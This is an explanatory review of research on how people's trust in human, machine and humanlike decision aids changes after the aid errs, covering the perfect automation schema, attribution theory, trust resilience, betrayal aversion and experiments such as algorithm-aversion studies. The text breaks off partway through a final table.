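# Humanlike and machinelike aids: how trust changes after errors

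## What is compared when an aid makes a mistake

People in hospitals, banks and control rooms now make decisions with advice from machines as well as from colleagues. Researchers who study trust in such aids examine, among other things, how a person's trust changes after the aid has been wrong. Suppose someone screens X-ray images for signs of cancer, and an aid gives a verdict on each image before the screener decides. The aid wrongly calls a scan full of bright, suspicious tissue harmless. The aid could be an experienced colleague, a plain computer program, or a program with a face and a voice, but the mistake is the same in each case. Researchers want to know whether the screener treats the next recommendation differently depending on which kind of aid made the mistake.

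Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, tested almost this case in an online experiment, but with an aid that had no face or voice. Participants judged ten simulated scans with the aid's help. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation badly underestimated the possibly malignant part of the image, putting it at 8 per cent when it was 59 per cent. The experimenters told some participants that the aid was an experienced colleague, others that it was an artificial intelligence, and others that it was an older decision support system with a fixed algorithm.

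Researchers have given three answers to the screener's case. The oldest is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect (a belief known as the perfect automation schema), so a machine loses more trust than a human adviser for the same mistake. In *Almost human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) argue that a machine with human features keeps trust better when its advice gets worse, an effect they call trust resilience. Rieger and colleagues found that people forgave human and artificial advisers about equally, but trusted the human expert more throughout. These answers partly conflict, but they rest on different comparisons and often on different measures of how an error affects trust, so some of the disagreement may come from the study designs rather than the participants.

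### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust, in this literature, is the attitude that an aid will help the user reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. The definition comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) describes as the most cited work on the subject. The review distinguishes trust from the beliefs about the aid on which it is based, and from reliance, which is what the user does with the advice. People tend to rely on machines they trust, but an operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a user who stops following an aid may still trust it.

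Researchers usually measure trust with a rating. Rieger and colleagues asked participants for one number from 0 to 100. When a reviewer doubted that one question was enough, they repeated part of the X-ray experiment with a longer standard questionnaire added, and the two measures agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.84. They measured reliance by how far each participant's final answer was from the aid's recommendation. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists other signs of reliance, such as how readily people hand a decision over, along with bodily signals such as skin conductance, which tends to fall as trust in a machine rises.

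Perceived reliability, the share of an aid's advice that the user thinks is correct, is narrower than trust. Unlike trust, it can be compared with a true value. In the X-ray experiment, the aid was right on either nine or all ten scans, and participants on average put its reliability at 77 per cent. A user could judge an aid correct nine times in ten and still not trust it if an error could kill someone.

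Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and how good the aid's advice is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Lucas and colleagues add that a judgement can be well or badly calibrated at any point in a person's use of an aid. A fall in trust after a mistake can therefore improve calibration. A screener who thought the program was infallible, and now thinks it is right nine times in ten, may have a more accurate view of it.

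Reliance can fail to match an aid's quality in two ways, usually called by the names Parasuraman and Riley gave them in 1997. Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. They trace much disuse to false alarms. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. Algorithm aversion, a term common in newer work, is close to disuse. It means reluctance to use an algorithm, particularly after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people.

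### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The first comparison is between a real colleague and a real program, each giving its own advice. A hospital has to make this comparison when it decides who or what will assist the screener, but it is the hardest to interpret because almost everything varies at once. The colleague and the program may differ in how often they are wrong, which scans they get wrong, and how much the screener thinks they know. If the colleague is a beginner and the program is the best on the market, greater trust in the program may only reflect a preference for experts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites work finding that how an experimenter describes the human and the algorithm changes how competent each appears, which could explain why some experiments find algorithm aversion and others find the reverse.

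An experimenter can remove most of these differences by keeping the advice identical and changing only the label. The usual definition of algorithm appreciation, the reverse of algorithm aversion, is based on this design. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines it as a greater readiness to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The same label can affect people differently. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), human experts wrote all of the advice, but the experimenters told some participants that an AI system had produced it. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

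Many experiments that compare human and machine aids vary only how the source of the advice is described. In the study by Rieger and colleagues, the "colleague" was a description on a screen, and the recommendations did not depend on it. The human expert in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, a study of sports assessments around the 2024 Olympic Games, also appeared only as text, without a voice or a face. Such designs are good for isolating what people believe about the source, but poor for studying how people respond to the mistakes machines actually make, some of which no human colleague would make. For example, a program might label a blank image as a tumour. That error would look strange if attributed to a person, so an experimenter who wants the advice to be believable under both labels has a reason to leave it out.

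Finally, a designer may want to know whether to give the program a face. The comparison is then between two machines that differ in how human they seem, and the user knows that both are machines. Giving a machine human features, or seeing it as humanlike, is called anthropomorphism. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found experiments that varied conversation style, voice, appearance and the way the system was introduced. The results were mixed, and several experiments found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions.

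Humanlike features can also give people information that a machinelike aid does not. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* discusses a partly automated car that displayed a shrugging cartoon character when it was uncertain. With the character on the display, people trusted the car more and calibrated their trust better. But the shrug also warned drivers that an error was more likely, and a plain warning light might have had the same effect. To attribute the effect to the humanlike figure itself, researchers would have to compare it with a plain machine that gives the same warning.

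A result from one of these comparisons does not necessarily apply to another. If people forgive colleagues more readily than programs, whether a program with a face gains some of that forgiveness depends on why people forgive the colleague. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of studies in medicine, reports two in which patients felt that a human can learn from past mistakes and that an AI system cannot grow in the same way. If that is the reason, a face would not help, because it does not make the program any better at learning. A pleasant voice, however, might soften the reaction to a program's error even if people treated colleagues and plain programs alike. A finding about labels also does not show how people react after months of work with the same aid, when the screener has a record of its hits and misses and needs the label less.

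In experiments by de Visser and colleagues, participants took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. De Visser and colleagues intend these as steps on a single scale of humanness, but this makes it easy to confuse two comparisons. The step from computer to avatar changes a machine's features, while the step from avatar to human replaces the machine with a person. If trust held up best for the human and no better for the avatar than for the computer, a trend line through all three could still slope upwards, but that would not be a reason to give programs faces.

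### What an error costs

Even with the comparison fixed, "people judge the machine more harshly" can mean more than one thing, because at least four quantities describe trust around an error: trust before the error, the size of the drop, trust after it, and the speed of recovery. In an invented example, a user rates three aids from 0 to 100 just before and just after each makes the same mistake.

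| Aid | Trust before | Trust after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 15 |

Trust in aid A drops by far the most, and its drop is still the largest as a share of each aid's starting trust. Aid C started low and had less trust to lose, but it ends up the least trusted. Which aid the user judged most harshly therefore depends on whether harshness means how much trust the error destroyed or how little is left.

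Published accounts of the perfect automation schema differ on whether they compare the drop in trust or the level it falls to. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* describes a steeper decline in trust after a machine's error than after a person's. Rieger and colleagues, summarising the same tradition, describe trust in the machine as falling below trust in the human. If A is the machine and B the human, both descriptions hold. If A is the machine and C the human, only the steeper decline holds, and the user still trusts the machine more. An experiment could therefore confirm one version of the theory and refute the other. Rieger and colleagues report a pattern different from both, in which trust drops by about the same amount from different starting points.

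Something like the case of A and C has turned up in real data. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) tracked how often people adopted investment advice from a human adviser and from an algorithm that gave no explanation. They began almost level, at 56 per cent for the human and 57.7 per cent for the algorithm. Over the following days the algorithm pulled ahead, and by day seven the gap was 16.3 per cent. Then the advice failed. Adoption fell to 54 per cent for the algorithm and 56 per cent for the human, close to where each had started. The algorithm lost far more, but only what it had gained that week. A researcher who looked only at the drop would report severe punishment of the machine, and one who looked only at the end would report next to no difference. (These figures measure reliance, and the participants came from an online platform whose users may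 be unusually at ease with technology.)

To see all four quantities, one has to measure often. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, point out that two people can report the same trust at one moment while the trust of one is rising and that of the other is falling. They had 75 people do a picture-recognition task with an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After each of forty trials participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, and the change on trial *i* was

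trust adjustment(*i*) = trust(*i*) − trust(*i* − 1).

Trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded. It fell further after a failure when the participant's final answer was wrong, so the size of the drop does not depend on the aid alone. If one screener catches the program's mistake and another acts on it, the second may lose more trust in the program.

The timing of an aid's advice can also affect how much trust people lose after an error. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, an AI sometimes wrongly rejected a correctly filled prescription. Pharmacists lost more trust when they saw the false alert after making their own decision than when the AI's assessment was visible from the start. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* followed trust over 21 written cases and found that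 it declined in one series of cases and stayed fairly stable in the other. A fair comparison of two aids has to keep all these conditions the same.

Rieger and colleagues measured trust once, after the tenth trial, so their "drop" is the difference in trust between people who saw an error and people who did not. The error came on trial seven, so the rating also reflects any trust people regained over the three correct recommendations that followed. If people recover trust faster with one kind of adviser than with another, a single late rating cannot distinguish a small drop from a quick recovery.

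Trust can recover after an error if the aid goes on to give good advice, or through trust repair, which is an action such as an apology or an explanation. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, treat the growth of trust, the effect of one error and the repair as separate phases. They found that explanations after an error helped trust to recover, in some cases beyond its starting point. They also conclude that trust in AI is more sensitive to errors than trust between people, but their evidence for this is thin because the experiment that followed trust through an error varied whether the advice was accurate and whether an explanation came afterwards, but not whether the adviser was human.

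### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to one aid or another, which can show that the source of the advice, or its label, caused a difference in trust. The experiments tend to be short (about ten minutes each in Rieger and colleagues' work), and participants seldom have much at stake. Some stage a single obvious error. Others, following de Visser and colleagues, make the advice gradually worse, which tests how long trust lasts but reveals less about how people react to one mistake. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* repeats that gradual design with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. Each participant took advice from all four agents (a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer), so differences between people cannot be mistaken for differences between agents, though what a participant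 learned from one agent might affect their response to the next.

Experiments on explanations and apologies hold the error constant and vary what follows it. They test how trust recovers, but unless they include a human adviser, they cannot show that trust in machines needs a different kind of repair from trust in people.

Questionnaires can measure beliefs that an experimenter cannot randomly assign. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire with two parts, one measuring high expectations of machines and the other measuring the all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or does not work at all. Researchers can use such a scale to study whose trust falls most after an error. A link between these beliefs and a larger loss of trust would fit the theory, but people who hold them may also differ from others in other ways that affect their trust.

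Reports from people who use an aid in daily life cover longer periods and real consequences, but nobody controls when the aid fails. The review of interaction design includes one study of this kind, in which users who saw their virtual assistant as more humanlike trusted its integrity more. The humanlike impression may have raised their trust, or they may have come to see the assistant as more humanlike because they trusted it.

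## Why people might react differently to human and machine errors

A screener might lose more trust in a program than in a colleague after an error because they expected more of the program, or because they think it is bound to repeat its mistake. They might also make social allowances for a colleague that they would not make for a plain program. If so, they might make some of the same allowances for a program with a face. But some researchers argue that human features can make the loss of trust worse, because people can feel betrayed by an aid that seems to have a mind of its own. Each of these ideas has implications for how much people trust an aid before an error, how far that trust drops, how much they trust the aid afterwards and how trust recovers.

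### The perfect automation schema

A schema is a set of expectations that people have about a kind of thing before they know the particular case. According to the theory, people's schema for machines includes near-perfect performance. Rieger and colleagues suggest that this is because people know they make mistakes themselves, so they expect mistakes from other people but not from machines.

The user therefore begins with more trust in the machine. A mistake by the machine stands out because it contradicts what the user expected. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* adds that high expectations lead people to pay too much attention to a machine's errors. A colleague's mistake is less of a surprise, so the user gives it less weight. After an error, trust in the machine falls steeply, and in some versions of the theory it falls below trust in the human.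 *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes the starting point as overtrust, which any error quickly erodes. If that is right, part of the fall corrects trust that was too high at the start.

Madhavan and Wiegmann developed the idea into an account of two separate schemas in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). People apply some of the norms of human relationships to machines, but still judge people and machines differently. They see a machine as invariant, doing the same thing every time, and judge it mainly on performance. They see a person as adaptable and fallible, and also consider the person's character. A screener who thinks a colleague is conscientious can therefore keep trusting them after one misread scan, but has little besides a program's record to judge it by.

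If expectations drive the fall in trust after an error, trust should fall most for the aids that seem most expert. Rieger and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that an error would reduce trust in an artificial intelligence more than in an older decision support system. An earlier result gave them some grounds for this prediction. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005) found that, in a luggage-screening task, errors reduced reliance on "expert" automation more than on "expert" humans. Participants nevertheless always trusted the automation more than the humans.

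The theory explains little about how trust recovers after an error. High expectations explain why a user might be more disappointed in a machine, but it is less clear why the user would end up trusting the machine less than a person who made the same mistake.

### How far high expectations can take the theory

A small calculation gives an idea of the size of this gap. It is an illustration of how a consistent reasoner would revise a belief, and the numbers are not estimates of what real users do. Suppose a user expects a machine to be right 93 per cent of the time and a human aid 77 per cent of the time, the expectations measured in an early experiment. Suppose also that each belief carries as much weight as 20 past recommendations. The user then reasons as if the machine had been right 18.6 times out of 20 and the human 15.4 times. One error adds a recommendation to each record but no success:

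machine: 18.6 / 21 = 88.6 per cent

human: 15.4 / 21 = 73.3 per cent

The machine loses 4.4 points and the human 3.7. The higher expectation does produce the larger drop, but only by 0.7 points, and the machine is still 15 points ahead. With equal weights, both aids lose the same share of their starting value (one twenty-first), so the aid that starts ahead stays ahead whatever the two starting figures are.

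The theory could still hold if a machine's error stands out so much that the user gives it extra weight. If the user counted the machine's single error as six errors, expected reliability would fall to 18.6 / 26, or 71.5 per cent, just below the human. Counting it as five would not be enough. Alternatively, the user's initial belief about the machine might be very weak. If it carried the weight of only three past recommendations rather than 20, one error would lower expected reliability to about 70 per cent. But a user whose belief changes that easily never had much confidence in it, which is hard to reconcile with the user being someone who is supposed to regard machines as nearly infallible.

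The result is very different if the user thinks that machines come in two conditions. Suppose they see a 90 per cent chance that the machine is sound and right 99 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance that it is broken and right only half the time. Before any advice, expected reliability is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.94.

A sound machine seldom errs and a broken one errs constantly, so an error is strong evidence that the machine is broken. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that it is broken becomes

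(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85.

Expected reliability is now about 57 per cent. The user started from almost the same expectation as before, 94 per cent instead of 93, but it dropped by 37 points instead of four because of the user's view of how machines fail. This view is a mild form of the all-or-none belief. The limited evidence on individual differences is consistent with the calculation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier work in which only all-or-none belief, not high expectations, significantly predicted how far trust fell after errors.

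A steep fall in trust can be rational. If a loose cable can corrupt the program's input, a screener who sees one absurd result has good reason to suspect all the others. The same reaction would be excessive if the program misjudged one scan in a hundred and each error were independent of the others.

The calculation also predicts how trust recovers, which the theory mostly leaves open. If the machine in the example gives three correct recommendations after its error, expected reliability climbs back to 79 per cent. After six, it reaches 95 per cent, slightly above where it began. But this recovery depends on the user accepting that a sound machine can err. Someone who thinks that a sound machine is right 100 per cent of the time will conclude from one error that this machine is broken, and no run of good advice can change that conclusion. Expected reliability drops from 95 to 50 per cent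 and stays there. Two people who describe their faith in machines in much the same way could therefore react very differently after an error.

An error also reduces trust less when it comes later. If the milder user sees six correct recommendations before the error, expected reliability falls only from 99 to 95 per cent, because the correct recommendations have already made it likely that the machine is sound. This fits research cited in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023), which found that errors early in an interaction damaged trust more. In the X-ray experiment, Rieger and colleagues asked for a trust rating three correct recommendations after the error. By then, this user would expect 98.4 per cent reliability, compared with 99 per cent for someone who had seen no error. The experiment would therefore almost certainly miss a mild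 all-or-none belief, though it could detect a strict one.

### Whether the error will happen again

A broken machine is one example of a lasting cause. In a 1985 theory that was not about machines, the psychologist Bernard Weiner proposed that people who experience a bad outcome look for its cause and judge its controllability and stability. Controllability concerns who or what was responsible. Stability concerns whether the cause will last, and so whether the outcome is likely to happen again. If the screener thinks that a colleague misread a scan because the colleague never learned to read that kind, the screener has more reason to expect another error next week than if the cause seems to be a bad night's sleep.

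Candrian and Scherer cite findings that people attribute technological failures to more stable causes than human failures, and lose more trust as a result. People tend to think that a program's error comes from its standard way of working and that the program cannot learn from it. They believe that humans, by contrast, improve with experience, notice exceptions to a rule and can explain their decisions. *Computer Says No* (2021), on algorithmic decision support in organisations, cites work by Prahl and Van Swol in which people had more confidence in a human's ability to adapt and correct errors.

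Attribution theory makes no prediction about trust before an error, because people start looking for a cause only after something goes wrong. After an error, it predicts a larger drop in trust for the machine than for the human. Which of them ends up less trusted also depends on how much people trusted each one beforehand. Trust in the machine should recover more slowly, because a few good recommendations do not remove a lasting cause of error. A screener who thinks the program misjudges dense tissue will still think so after it reads five easy scans correctly.

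The theory also allows for differences between machines. Candrian and Scherer distinguish rule-based systems, which follow fixed instructions written by experts, from systems that learn from data. They predicted that users would forgive a system more readily if it was described as "AI" rather than "algorithmic", because users would think a learning system less likely to repeat the error. Rieger and colleagues expected the reverse, based on the perfect automation schema. They reasoned that an AI would seem more expert, so users would lose more trust in it after an error.

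Either prediction could be right about how people react, even if their judgement is poor. Many systems that learned from data do not keep learning from each error once they are in use, so the word "AI" may lead people to expect improvement that won't happen. A lasting cause of error can also be easier to work around than a temporary one. If the screener knows that a program fails only on dense tissue, they can ignore it there and rely on it for the rest. A colleague's tiredness is temporary, but the screener may have no idea which scans it affected. And if a program really does the same thing every time, its successes should be more informative as well as its failures, so it is inconsistent to expect only the errors to recur.

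Task difficulty further complicates the comparison. According to research that Candrian and Scherer review, people lose more trust in a machine when it fails at a task they find easy than when it fails at a hard one. Attribution could explain this. Users can blame a missed finding on the difficulty of the scan, but there seems to be no excuse for missing something that anyone would see, so they look for a fault inside the machine. But an error on an easy task is also more surprising, so it would be better evidence that the machine is broken. The finding therefore does little to show whether attribution or the perfect automation schema is the better explanation.

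### Social rules for humanlike machines

De Visser and colleagues were interested in machines that look or behave like people, and started from a disagreement between two research traditions. Some researchers hold that people apply the same social norms to computers as to other people, while theories of human–automation interaction hold that people respond to machines in distinctive ways.

Taken strictly, the social view holds that people apply the same norms to a human colleague and even a plain program, which gives little reason to expect them to forgive one more readily than the other. Trust resilience requires a weaker claim, that people apply these norms more strongly the more human a machine seems. A face, a name or a conversational voice prompts habits that people have learned with other people, even when users don't believe the program is a person. One such habit is to allow for the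 occasional mistake. People should therefore treat an error by a more humanlike machine more like a colleague's, and their trust should break down more slowly.

This argument depends on people already being more lenient towards colleagues than towards plain machines. The perfect automation schema provides that premise, so the two theories conflict less than they seem to.

The theory therefore predicts that people will lose less trust in a humanlike machine than in a plain one after an error, and will trust it more afterwards. Trust should also recover more easily if the humanlike machine apologises, because an apology is a social act and the user is already responding socially. Trust before the error is harder to predict. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites research in which human voices and faces made AI systems seem warmer and more competent. It distinguishes cognitive trust,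 which rests on judgements of ability and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on warmth and emotional bonds.

An error bears on the two kinds of trust differently. A wrong verdict on a scan is direct evidence against the aid's competence, so it could reduce any extra cognitive trust that the face produced, but it isn't evidence that the aid was unfriendly. Human features might therefore protect trust if they mainly make the aid seem warm, but increase disappointment if they mainly raise expectations of its ability. An experiment that asks for a single trust rating would mix the two effects.

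In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser put less weight on appearance. They define trust as a user's confidence that they can predict when the machine will err. A human face may lead newcomers to expect humanlike ability, but experience soon corrects the expectation. They cite a study in which novices placed more trust in robots with humanlike head movements until they understood what the robots could do. On this view, whether the user expected the error matters much more than how human the machine looks. Users would easily lose trust in a highly reliable machine whose failures are unexplained, but could keep trusting a less reliable one that signals when it is uncertain.

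### Betrayal by a machine that seems to have a mind

Human features can also suggest agency, the capacity to think, plan and act. *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* describes three ways this could affect trust. An AI that seems more agentic also seems more capable, which raises trust. The user's trust then depends more on their opinion of the AI and less on their opinion of its designer. Finally, the user expects to suffer more if the AI lets them down, because people particularly dislike betrayal, and this lowers trust. Making an AI seem more agentic may therefore raise or lower trust overall.

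INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* applies the argument to assistants and self-driving cars that designers have given a name, a gender and a voice. These features may make the AI appear capable and benevolent, but users then feel more betrayed if it fails or acts against their interests. Fear of betrayal can therefore keep trust low before anything has gone wrong, and the experience of betrayal can deepen the drop after a failure. Recovery also seems likely to be slow, since a run of correct verdicts would do little to reassure someone who feels deceived, though the argument itself does not go that far.

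Two experiments support part of this. *Till Tech Do Us Part* used an experimental financial market in which human and algorithmic advisers carried the same risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made participants significantly less willing to delegate to the human expert, and their reluctance to take the human's advice reduced their later earnings by 20 per cent. They showed no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, by Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, used a trust game, in which one player hands money to another and risks getting little back. The other player was either a human or a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities. Participants trusted the humans less, even after the researchers allowed for beliefs about how others would behave and for attitudes to unknown odds.

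These results suggest that a plain machine has an advantage because people do not fear betrayal by a machine the way they fear betrayal by a person. The results do not establish that a face or a voice removes this advantage, because neither comparison was between a plain machine and a humanlike one. An assistant may need much more than a pleasant name before a user could feel betrayed by it.

Whether people feel betrayed also depends on the kind of failure. A financial adviser can profit at the client's expense, and a player in a trust game can keep the money, but a colleague who misjudges a scan has usually just made a mistake, which the screener has little reason to take personally. Betrayal therefore explains reactions to advice that looks self-serving or careless better than it explains reactions to honest errors. In most experiments on aids that err, the errors have no apparent motive.

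### Observations that would tell the theories apart

The predictions are easier to compare side by side. The entries on recovery are partly inference, since most of the theories deal mainly with the fall in trust.

| Theory | Comparison | Trust before | Drop | Trust after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect automation schema | Machine against person | Higher for the machine | Larger for the machine | Lower for the machine | Quick or absent, depending on the all-or-none belief |
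| Stability attribution | Machine against person | No prediction | Larger for the machine | Depends on the starting level | Slower for the machine |
| Social rules | Humanlike against plain machine | Probably higher for the humanlike | Smaller for the humanlike | Higher for the humanlike | Easier for the humanlike, especially after an apology |
| Betrayal | Humanlike against plain machine | Higher or lower for the humanlike | Larger for the humanlike if the failure looks like a breach of trust | Depends on the starting level | Probably slower for the humanlike |

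A larger drop in trust for the machine would fit both the perfect automation schema and stability attribution, so it isn't enough to distinguish between them. Measuring trust before the error is more useful, because if users start with less trust in the machine than in the person, the schema's first assumption is wrong, while attribution theory could still be correct. Researchers could also keep the error the same and tell some users that its cause was temporary and others that it was permanent. Attribution theory predicts a smaller drop when the cause was temporary. So does the all-or-none belief, if users take "temporary" to mean that the machine has been fixed, but high expectations alone predict no difference. Comparing a system called "AI" with one described as following fixed rules is a cleaner test, because the two theories predict opposite results.

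To find out whether high expectations or all-or-none belief causes a steep fall in trust, experimenters need to measure both before the error and make the machine err early, before people have seen it work well. They also need to collect repeated trust ratings afterwards. Trust should stay low among people who hold the all-or-none belief strongly, but recover after a few correct recommendations among those who hold it weakly.

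If people trust a humanlike machine and a plain one equally at first, and the two make identical errors, a smaller drop in trust for the humanlike one would support the trust resilience theory. A fair test of the betrayal theory would need some errors that look self-interested, such as an adviser recommending a product that earns the adviser's owner a commission. Humanlike features could well reduce the loss of trust after an honest mistake but increase it after an error that looks self-interested, in which case each theory would be right about a different kind of error.

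None of the four theories predicts that people will forgive both kinds of adviser equally but trust AI less throughout. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, in *Imperfect Automation Schema*, add that trust in both recovers slowly and in the same way. Despite its name, the imperfect automation schema describes a result and does not explain it. Ordinary belief updating comes close to producing it. If a user expects 85 per cent reliability from the human expert and 70 per cent from the AI, and each belief again carries the weight of 20 recommendations, one error lowers them to 81 and 67 per cent. After three correct recommendations, they rise to 83 and 71 per cent. This explanation requires no special way of reacting to machines, but it does require a reason for the lower starting point. Candrian and Scherer mention that people suspect systems of overlooking what is particular to a case and being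 unable to take in qualitative information, which might explain why trust in AI starts lower.

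## Early experiments comparing human and automated aids

In the X-ray experiment, participants trusted the human expert more than the AI. Twenty years earlier, students at a university in Oklahoma had expected a machine to make less than a third as many errors as a person. Much of the theory about how people react to machine errors comes from that result and a few other experiments of the period. The automated aids in those experiments were simple by present standards, such as a detector that gave a yes or no or a formula that produced a number, and the human aid was often just another student.

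### A soldier hidden in the terrain

*The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with about 275 students. The students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a soldier was hidden in each one. The experimenters told some students that their aid was a contrast detector and others that it was a previous participant.

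Before starting, students estimated how many errors the aid would make on 200 slides. On average they expected 14.19 from the machine and 46.17 from the person, or about 7 and 23 per cent. Most students could still have expected the machine to be perfect, because an average of about 14 would also result if seven in ten expected no errors and the rest expected about 47.

The students later chose whether to be judged on their own answers or on the aid's. They tended to choose their own, and did so more often when the aid was a machine than when it was a person, although their ratings favoured the machine. When they wrote down their reasons, some said they trusted themselves more than the aid, and some recalled slides that the aid had got wrong.

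The experiments measured expectations, choices and written reasons, and the collapse of trust is inferred from these. The students' ratings favoured the machine but their choices went against it, and Dzindolet and colleagues explained the discrepancy by assuming a perfect automation schema. High expectations at the start and disuse at the end are consistent with trust collapsing at the first error, but also with trust declining slowly, or hardly changing while the students preferred their own judgement.

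The students' written reasons slightly favour the first reading, because some mentioned particular errors. However, people who have to justify a choice will look for a reason to cite, and an aid's mistake is an obvious one. A 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens also suggests that people prefer their own judgement for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own performance and was exactly as good. A general preference for one's own judgement can't explain why the students disused the machine more than the person, but it does mean that much of the disuse had little to do with the aid being a machine.

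### Handing over a pump

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, had already compared human and automated partners more directly. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, some to an automatic controller and others to what they thought was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases, so the two partners performed identically. When the partner's performance declined, trust dropped quickly whichever partner people thought they had.

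That result counts against the perfect automation schema, which predicts a steeper fall in trust for the machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues did find that people handed over control more when they trusted their partner more, but this relationship was weaker for the supposed human. In their second experiment, participants were more likely to hand over the pump if they thought the other operator would see them as untrustworthy, but only with a human partner. One possible explanation is that people feel responsible for whatever a machine does under their supervision, but share responsibility with a human colleague.

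If trust affects reliance more strongly for machines than for humans, an error can reduce reliance on a machine more even when it reduces trust in both equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault lowers trust in each partner by 20 points. Each lost point reduces the share of time that people hand over control by one percentage point for the machine, but only half a point for the human. Reliance then falls by 20 percentage points for the machine and 10 for the human. A researcher who recorded only choices would wrongly conclude that people are less forgiving of machines. This could explain some of the disuse in the terrain experiments.

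### Advisers presented as novices or experts

In the luggage-screening research mentioned earlier, Madhavan and Wiegmann varied how skilled the partner was supposed to be, which the pump experiments did not. Participants read a description of an adviser, who was either a person or a machine and either a novice or an expert, and rated the adviser before seeing any of its advice. At both levels of skill, they expected the machine to be more reliable than the person. They also trusted the novice machine more than the novice human, but they trusted the expert machine less than the expert human, even though they expected it to be right more often.

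In the second part, participants searched images of luggage with advice that was right either 90 or 70 per cent of the time. They accepted more advice from the novice machine than from the novice human. Reliance on expert machines fell more than reliance on expert humans, but only when the advice was right 70 per cent of the time.

This is better evidence for the schema than the terrain experiments provide, because both advisers had the same label and the same error rate. But it shows how people respond to a poor adviser, not to a single error. An "expert" that is wrong about three bags in ten does not deserve the label, and people were quicker to act on this when the expert was a machine. Madhavan and Wiegmann's results also suggest that low expectations can harm trust. People who believed an automated aid was newly developed expected little of it, yet they seemed especially sensitive when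 it missed something easy to spot.

### Betting on a forecasting model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the reluctance to use algorithms its usual name. Many studies since the 1950s had found that statistical formulas outperformed human forecasters, and an analysis of 136 studies found an average advantage of 10 per cent, yet people often still relied on human forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people abandon algorithms because they see them make mistakes.

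They tested this in five studies with two forecasting tasks. In three of the studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw real applicants' test scores, interview ratings, work experience and other information, and predicted the percentile at which each applicant had ranked among their classmates. In the other two, participants predicted how each US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

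Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts next to the true results. Another made its own forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. There were 15 practice forecasts in the admissions task and 10 in the airline task. Participants then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. The human was the participant, except in the last study, where it was someone who had taken part in the first. (The remaining study showed everyone both sets of forecasts and varied the payment rule. People still tended to avoid the model, most of all when the rule made a correct forecast easy.)

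Betting on the model was the better choice in every group. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 per cent more in the airline task. But in all four studies, people were less likely to choose the model if they had seen its forecasts. Seeing the human's forecasts did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in the first airline study the difference could have been due to chance.

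Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had seen neither forecaster with people who had seen only the one they were rating.

| Task and human forecaster | Model: unseen | Model: seen | Human: unseen | Human: seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, participant | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
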